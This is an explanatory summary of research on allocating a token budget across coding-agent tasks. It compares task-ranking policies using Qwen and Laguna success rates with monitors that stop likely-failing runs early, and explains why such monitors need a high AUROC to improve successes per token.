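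In the Qwen runs, taking the tasks in turn solved an average of 53.0 tasks with two million tokens. Ranking the tasks by Laguna's success rate divided by Qwen's average token use solved 166.6, close to the 172.9 solved using Qwen's own success rate. Laguna's success rates work almost as well because the two models tend to fail on the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.86 between their success rates.

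However, some of this gain comes from knowing which tasks are cheap. Both rankings used Qwen's costs, calculated from all its recorded runs, while the policy of taking tasks in turn didn't. An overseer whose agent had never attempted the tasks would have to estimate these costs. Comparing the rankings with a policy that started with the cheapest tasks would have shown how much of the gain is due to difficulty.

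The researchers then added a monitor that could stop a run after turn 5 of the Laguna simulation. When combined with an adaptive policy for choosing tasks, the monitor reduced the number of tasks solved by 0.6 to 4.2, depending on the budget, but none of these reductions was larger than chance would explain. Using only the monitor solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than using only the policy.

In simulations of monitors with a chosen within-task AUROC, adding a monitor began to help at about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens and at about 0.93 with five million. Real monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55 this early in a run. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor made no difference at budgets from two to ten million tokens and helped only at 25 million.

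The thresholds are high because an overseer who chooses tasks well has few failing runs left to stop. Suppose the chosen tasks succeed 90% of the time and a run has used a tenth of its tokens by turn 5. Finishing the run takes nine-tenths as many tokens as a new one on a similar task, so stopping it raises successes per token only if its chance of success has fallen below 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. If the monitor's scores are normally distributed and its within-task AUROC is 0.55, that happens in about one run in 100,000. With an AUROC of 0.84, the monitor would stop 57% of the failing runs and 11% of the successful ones, but successes per token would rise by only about 4%.

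By the same reasoning, the minimum of 0.84 would be lower if the agent failed more of the chosen tasks, or if stopping a run saved more of its cost. An overseer who must finish every task, including the hard ones, has more failing runs to stop, so even a weaker monitor may help.

Another option is to wait longer, since the differences between runs grow over time. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite FailFast–RestartSmart, a system that raises no alarms in the first 20 steps and learns partly from pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task. Its developers report that it uses 15–20% fewer tokens on coding tasks, with false alarms on 5% of runs.
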